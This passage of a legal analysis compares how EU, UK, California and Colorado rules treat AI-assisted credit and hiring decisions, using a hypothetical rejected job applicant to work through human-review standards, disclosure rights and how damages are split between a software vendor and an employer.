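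The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers a right to an explanation and a review by a person when a credit assessment "involves" automated processing. That wording covers such assessments whether an employee only clicks "decline" or reads the whole file.

| Tool | Who must respond | What the person gets | Does it help with the refused loan? | Does it help the injured patient? |
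|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive: disclosure | The company that the person sues | Relevant evidence that the company holds | No | Yes |
| Product Liability Directive: presumptions | The company that the person sues | A defect or causal link without full proof | No | Yes |
| GDPR: explanation | Whoever is responsible for the automated decision | How their data led to the result | Yes, if the decision is legally automated | Only if the decision is legally automated |
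| AI Act: Article 86 | The deployer | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Yes, once the rules apply | Yes, once the rules apply |
| AI Act: logs | The developer and deployer | No direct access | Only through a court or regulator | Only through a court or regulator |

### Software as a product in American courts

Product liability in the United States is mainly state law, and courts there have disagreed about whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the developer of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son took his own life. Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let her product liability claims proceed. Conway treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design, but not where they concerned "ideas or expressions" within it. The EU directive separates software from information in much the same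 way.

Conway also let the mother pursue claims against Google as an alleged component maker. The ruling came before trial, so it did not establish that the app was defective. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026.

US product liability law would not help the loan applicant much either, because most states do not allow such claims for purely financial loss. But American claimants have broader access to evidence. Before trial they can demand documents from the defendant and subpoena them from other companies, so a patient who sues only the developer can still seek the hospital's records. The policyholders suing Cigna obtained nearly 2.1 million pages through pre-trial disclosure. These powers apply in civil cases generally, so an applicant who sues a lender for discrimination could use them to seek the developer's test results.

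## One rejected job applicant under five sets of rules

A hiring case makes it easier to trace who pays than a lending case does, because a rejected job applicant can often claim under discrimination law, while a refused borrower has trouble recovering a purely financial loss.

Suppose a delivery company uses a vendor's software to score 400 applicants for dispatcher jobs, half of them women. The software marks down anyone with a gap of more than six months in their work history. This lowers women's scores more often than men's, because more women have taken time off to care for children. One woman has every qualification in the advertisement but took ten months off after having a child. She scores 57, below the employer's interview cutoff of 60, and the employer rejects her.

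The recruiter might have handled the applications in one of three ways:

- **A:** The recruiter rejects everyone below 60 without opening a file.
- **B:** The recruiter opens each file for a few seconds and agrees with the software on 398 of the 400.
- **C:** The recruiter reads every file with the score in view and disagrees with the software on 60 of them. This applicant seems borderline, and her low score settles it.

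This hypothetical case is set in Hamburg, Leeds, Los Angeles and Denver in March 2027. The vendor's usage policy, like Anthropic's, requires a qualified person to meaningfully review each recommendation before anyone acts on it. For Colorado, "automated" in the table means that the software materially influenced the decision.

| Rules | A: opens no files | B: a few seconds per file | C: reads every file | In force in early December 2026? |
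|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR | Automated | Probably automated (uncertain) | Not automated | Yes |
| UK: 2025 Act | Automated | Probably automated (uncertain) | Not automated | Yes |
| California: ADMT rules | Automated | Probably automated (uncertain) | Not automated | No, from 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado: SB 26-189 | Automated | Automated | Presumed automated, but the employer can rebut this (uncertain) | No, from 1 January 2027 |
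| Vendor's usage policy | Broken | Probably broken (uncertain) | Not broken, if the employer told her about the AI | Yes |

### No files and brief glances

If the recruiter opens no files, the outcome is seriously arguable only in Colorado, where the employer might say that its own cutoff rejected the applicant. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) included a possible defence for employers that had consistently applied another documented factor, "such as a GPA cut-off". Crenshaw would go further and exclude tools that apply fixed human criteria, arguing that they exercise no discretion. But unlike a grade average, the applicant's score of 57 was produced by the software. The employer set the cutoff at 60, and the software determined who fell below it. In *Colorado Pares Back Its AI Act* (2026), the law firm ZwillGen describes systems that filter out candidates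 before a person sees them as "almost certainly in scope".

Under a looser usage policy, such as Google's, the employer might comply as long as someone supervised the overall results.

The recruiter who spends a few seconds on each file is harder to classify. The two disagreements suggest that the recruiter sometimes looks, and a few seconds is long enough to notice a missing licence. But it's too short to weigh a ten-month gap against years of relevant experience, so the employer has a weak case for calling this particular rejection a human decision. The UK regulator gives a very similar example of a manager who glances at low-scoring candidates, though its guidance isn't final, and neither the UK nor California sets a minimum review time.

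In Hamburg the employer has a further problem, because the scoring itself might be an automated decision. A recruiter who agrees with the software 99.5% of the time relies on it about as heavily as the banks in SCHUFA relied on credit scores, though it is uncertain whether that judgment extends to licensed software.

### The recruiter who reads every file

Only Colorado might still treat the careful recruiter's decision as automated. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce complains in its *Comment on Colorado ADMT* that the state's definitions are broader than California's and the GDPR's, and in this case they are. But the consequences are milder in Colorado, which requires notices and a chance of review, whereas the GDPR prohibits an automated rejection unless an exception applies.

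In August the Colorado Department of Law proposed two versions of the test. Under the stricter one, Fisher Phillips explains, a recommendation that only slightly influenced a decision would probably count. That version would have covered this applicant, since her score made the difference. The other version let employers argue that independent factors played a "significantly larger role", and the attorney general chose it for the October draft.

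Colorado's attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November, according to Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a recruiting newsletter. In the wording Staney quotes, Colorado presumes that a score influenced a decision if the employer reviewed it before or during the process. The October draft applied this presumption only if the score was also consistent with the outcome. Employers can now cite disagreement with the software as evidence to rebut the presumption.

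That partly answers Crenshaw's objection that the draft penalised accurate reviewers, but by extending the presumption to reviewers who disagree. A recruiter could avoid the presumption by deciding before looking at the score.

In an example from the rules much like this case, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews each candidate and looks at the AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. Relevant factors include whether the manager independently analysed substantial information, had the authority and expertise to decide, and had "the time reasonably necessary" to do so. Time was barely a factor in the main legal tests before these rules.

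The careful recruiter can point to 60 disagreements and, ideally, notes on each file. For most of the 400 applicants, that may be enough to keep the decision outside Colorado's Act. The Act may still cover the rejection of the woman who scored 57, if the notes show that her score determined the outcome. The same recruiter, using the same software on the same afternoon, could therefore make some decisions that the Act covers and others that it doesn't.

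### Starting dates and exemptions

If the employer had rejected her in December 2026, neither California's ADMT rules nor Colorado's Act would have applied. Colorado's start is also uncertain. Staney reports that the adopted rules were not yet final in early December, and that a court order had paused enforcement until two weeks after a ruling in xAI's lawsuit. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, dates that suit to April 2026, before the new Act became law. The pause presumably does not stop the applicant from suing for discrimination, because she can bring her case without the attorney general.

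The EU's AI Act adds nothing for her yet, because its high-risk rules don't apply to hiring tools until December 2027.

Some employers in Los Angeles would be exempt because of their size. According to Zweifel-Keegan, California's rules cover a business only if it has annual revenue above roughly $28 million, handles the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or gets more than half its revenue from selling or sharing such information. A delivery company might meet the second condition just by keeping the addresses it delivers to. Colorado's Act has no size threshold and also covers nonprofits.

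### What the applicant finds out

The classification affects how easily she can find out that software scored her. In Los Angeles, an employer whose recruiter opens no files must notify applicants before using the software. The employer must disclose whether the output is the only factor in the decision and what role a person plays. To answer honestly, this employer would have to disclose that the score determines the outcome and that nobody reads applications from people below the cutoff.

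That employer might not have offered applicants a way to opt out or appeal, because California exempts tools used solely to assess a person's ability to do a job. The exemption applies only if the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. If a court finds that the penalty for gaps was discriminatory, the employer was never entitled to the exemption, and it may learn this only after a rejected applicant sues.

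In Denver, the employer must explain the software's role within 30 days of rejecting her. The adopted rules give it 15 days to answer a request for more information, according to Staney. If she asks for human review, the employer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and AI "may not assist" the reviewer.

This review would probably help her more than the right to correct personal data, because her file is accurate. The fault is in how much the software penalised the gap, and the right to correction doesn't cover scores.

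But she might be able to see the score. The October draft treated an applicant's final rank or score as personal data that the employer must disclose on request. Crenshaw objected that people could use disclosed scores to work out how a model operates. That concern is more convincing for fraud detection than for hiring, where one applicant's score reveals little about the model but could help her show why she lost the job.

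If the recruiter read every file in Leeds, Hamburg or Los Angeles, the employer wouldn't owe the applicant the information required only for automated decisions. The vendor's policy would still require the employer to tell her that AI had produced the recommendation, but she probably couldn't enforce this because she isn't a party to the contract between them.

### Who pays the $200,000

Suppose she sues and a court awards her $200,000 for unlawful discrimination. The court finds the vendor 40% at fault because it never tested the gap penalty for its effect on women, and the employer 60% at fault because its staff noticed that women were scoring lower and kept using the software. Suppose also that the contract caps the vendor's liability to the employer at $60,000.

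| Situation | Vendor bears | Employer bears |
|---|---|---|
| A Colorado court divides the damages by relative fault | $80,000 | $120,000 |
| The employer must pay everything and recovers up to the cap | $60,000 | $140,000 |
| The employer used the software for an unintended purpose | $0 | $200,000 |

The $80,000 and $120,000 shares apply if the Denver applicant sues both companies and Colorado's rule on relative fault governs the award. The cap doesn't reduce what the vendor owes her, because she never agreed to it. If she sues only the employer, it may try to bring the vendor into the case, since Colorado's legislature kept the state's ordinary rules on joining parties.

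Elsewhere, the employer might have to pay the full $200,000 and then rely on its contract to recover the vendor's $80,000 share. The cap limits that recovery to $60,000, so the employer bears $140,000. The employer recovers the $60,000 only if the vendor broke a promise in the contract. Standard terms don't guarantee accurate outputs or cover discrimination claims, so the employer could easily recover nothing.

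Suppose the vendor's manual describes the software as a way to decide which applications to read first. A recruiter who uses it to reject people without reading their applications is arguably using it in a way the vendor didn't intend. If a Colorado court agrees, the vendor owes nothing under the Act's liability rules, and the employer may bear all $200,000. If the recruiter follows the manual and reads every application, the vendor would still owe its 40% share.

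The manual wouldn't necessarily settle whether the vendor is liable, because a developer can also be liable for a use that it marketed or configured. If the manual rules out automatic rejection but the software has a setting for it, the vendor has presumably configured the software for that use.

Careful review could leave the Denver employer paying more of the damages. If it proves that the score did not materially influence the decision, the Act's notice duties do not apply, but neither does the rule that makes the vendor share the damages. The employer would hope to defeat the discrimination claim by showing that its recruiter had reached an independent judgment. If it lost anyway, it might have no claim against the vendor under the Act for a share of the damages, and could pay up to $200,000 instead of $120,000.

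### Whether the ban on indemnities reaches the cap

It is unclear whether Colorado's ban on indemnities for discrimination also covers liability caps. The answer would matter if the Denver employer had paid the whole award and wanted to recover the vendor's $80,000.

The employer would argue that the $60,000 cap has the effect of holding the vendor harmless for $20,000 of its own share. The vendor would reply that a cap limits a payment and doesn't shift it to someone else. It could add that the provision refers to an "indemnitee", an unusual term for a company that only owes less.

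Law firms' summaries don't resolve this. Holland & Knight (2026) mentions only provisions that indemnify a party, ZwillGen adds terms that hold a party harmless, and Cozen O'Connor stresses the words "own acts or omissions". The vendor's reading seems slightly more natural when the cap leaves the vendor liable for most of its share. That reading is harder to defend for lower caps, since a $1 cap would differ little from the protection the Act forbids.

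With these figures the dispute is worth only $20,000, but it would be worth $65,000 if the employer paid the vendor $15,000 a year and the contract capped liability at one year's fees.

### The duty not to discriminate

The employer has the same duty not to discriminate in every version of the case, regardless of whether the decision was automated or anyone broke the usage policy. An employer that unlawfully rejects women can't defend itself by showing that a person or software made the decision.

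The recruiter's actions can still affect whether discrimination occurs and how easily the applicant can prove it. Suppose 100 of the 200 men and 70 of the 200 women score at least 60. If the recruiter opens no files, 50% of the men and 35% of the women get interviews. The impact ratio is then 0.70, below the usual warning level of 0.8.

The recruiter who reads every file might add 28 women and 12 men from below the cutoff, and drop 8 women and 12 men from above it. Then 50% of the men and 45% of the women get interviews, and the ratio rises to 0.90. This makes the applicant's statistical evidence much weaker, although she still lost the interview because of the penalty for gaps. She would want the court to look at the software's scores, while the employer would want it to look at the final list.

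### The change that mattered most

Using the software for an unintended purpose shifted $80,000 of liability from the vendor to the employer, more than any other change and four times as much as the cap. The employer's liability could therefore depend more on a sentence in the vendor's manual, or a setting in the software, than on how long the recruiter spent on each file.

The recruiter's conduct had more effect on whether the decision counted as automated. Opening each file for a few seconds probably made no difference under any of the rules. Reading the files and being willing to disagree put the decision outside the EU, UK and California rules, and kept the employer within the vendor's policy.

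That change could also save the employer from fines. ZwillGen puts the maximum penalty in Colorado at $20,000 per violation for most people, and each consumer can count as a separate violation. If the employer rejected 230 applicants below the cutoff and sent none of them the required explanation, the fines could in theory reach $4.6 million. An employer that fixed the problem within the usual 60 days might pay nothing.
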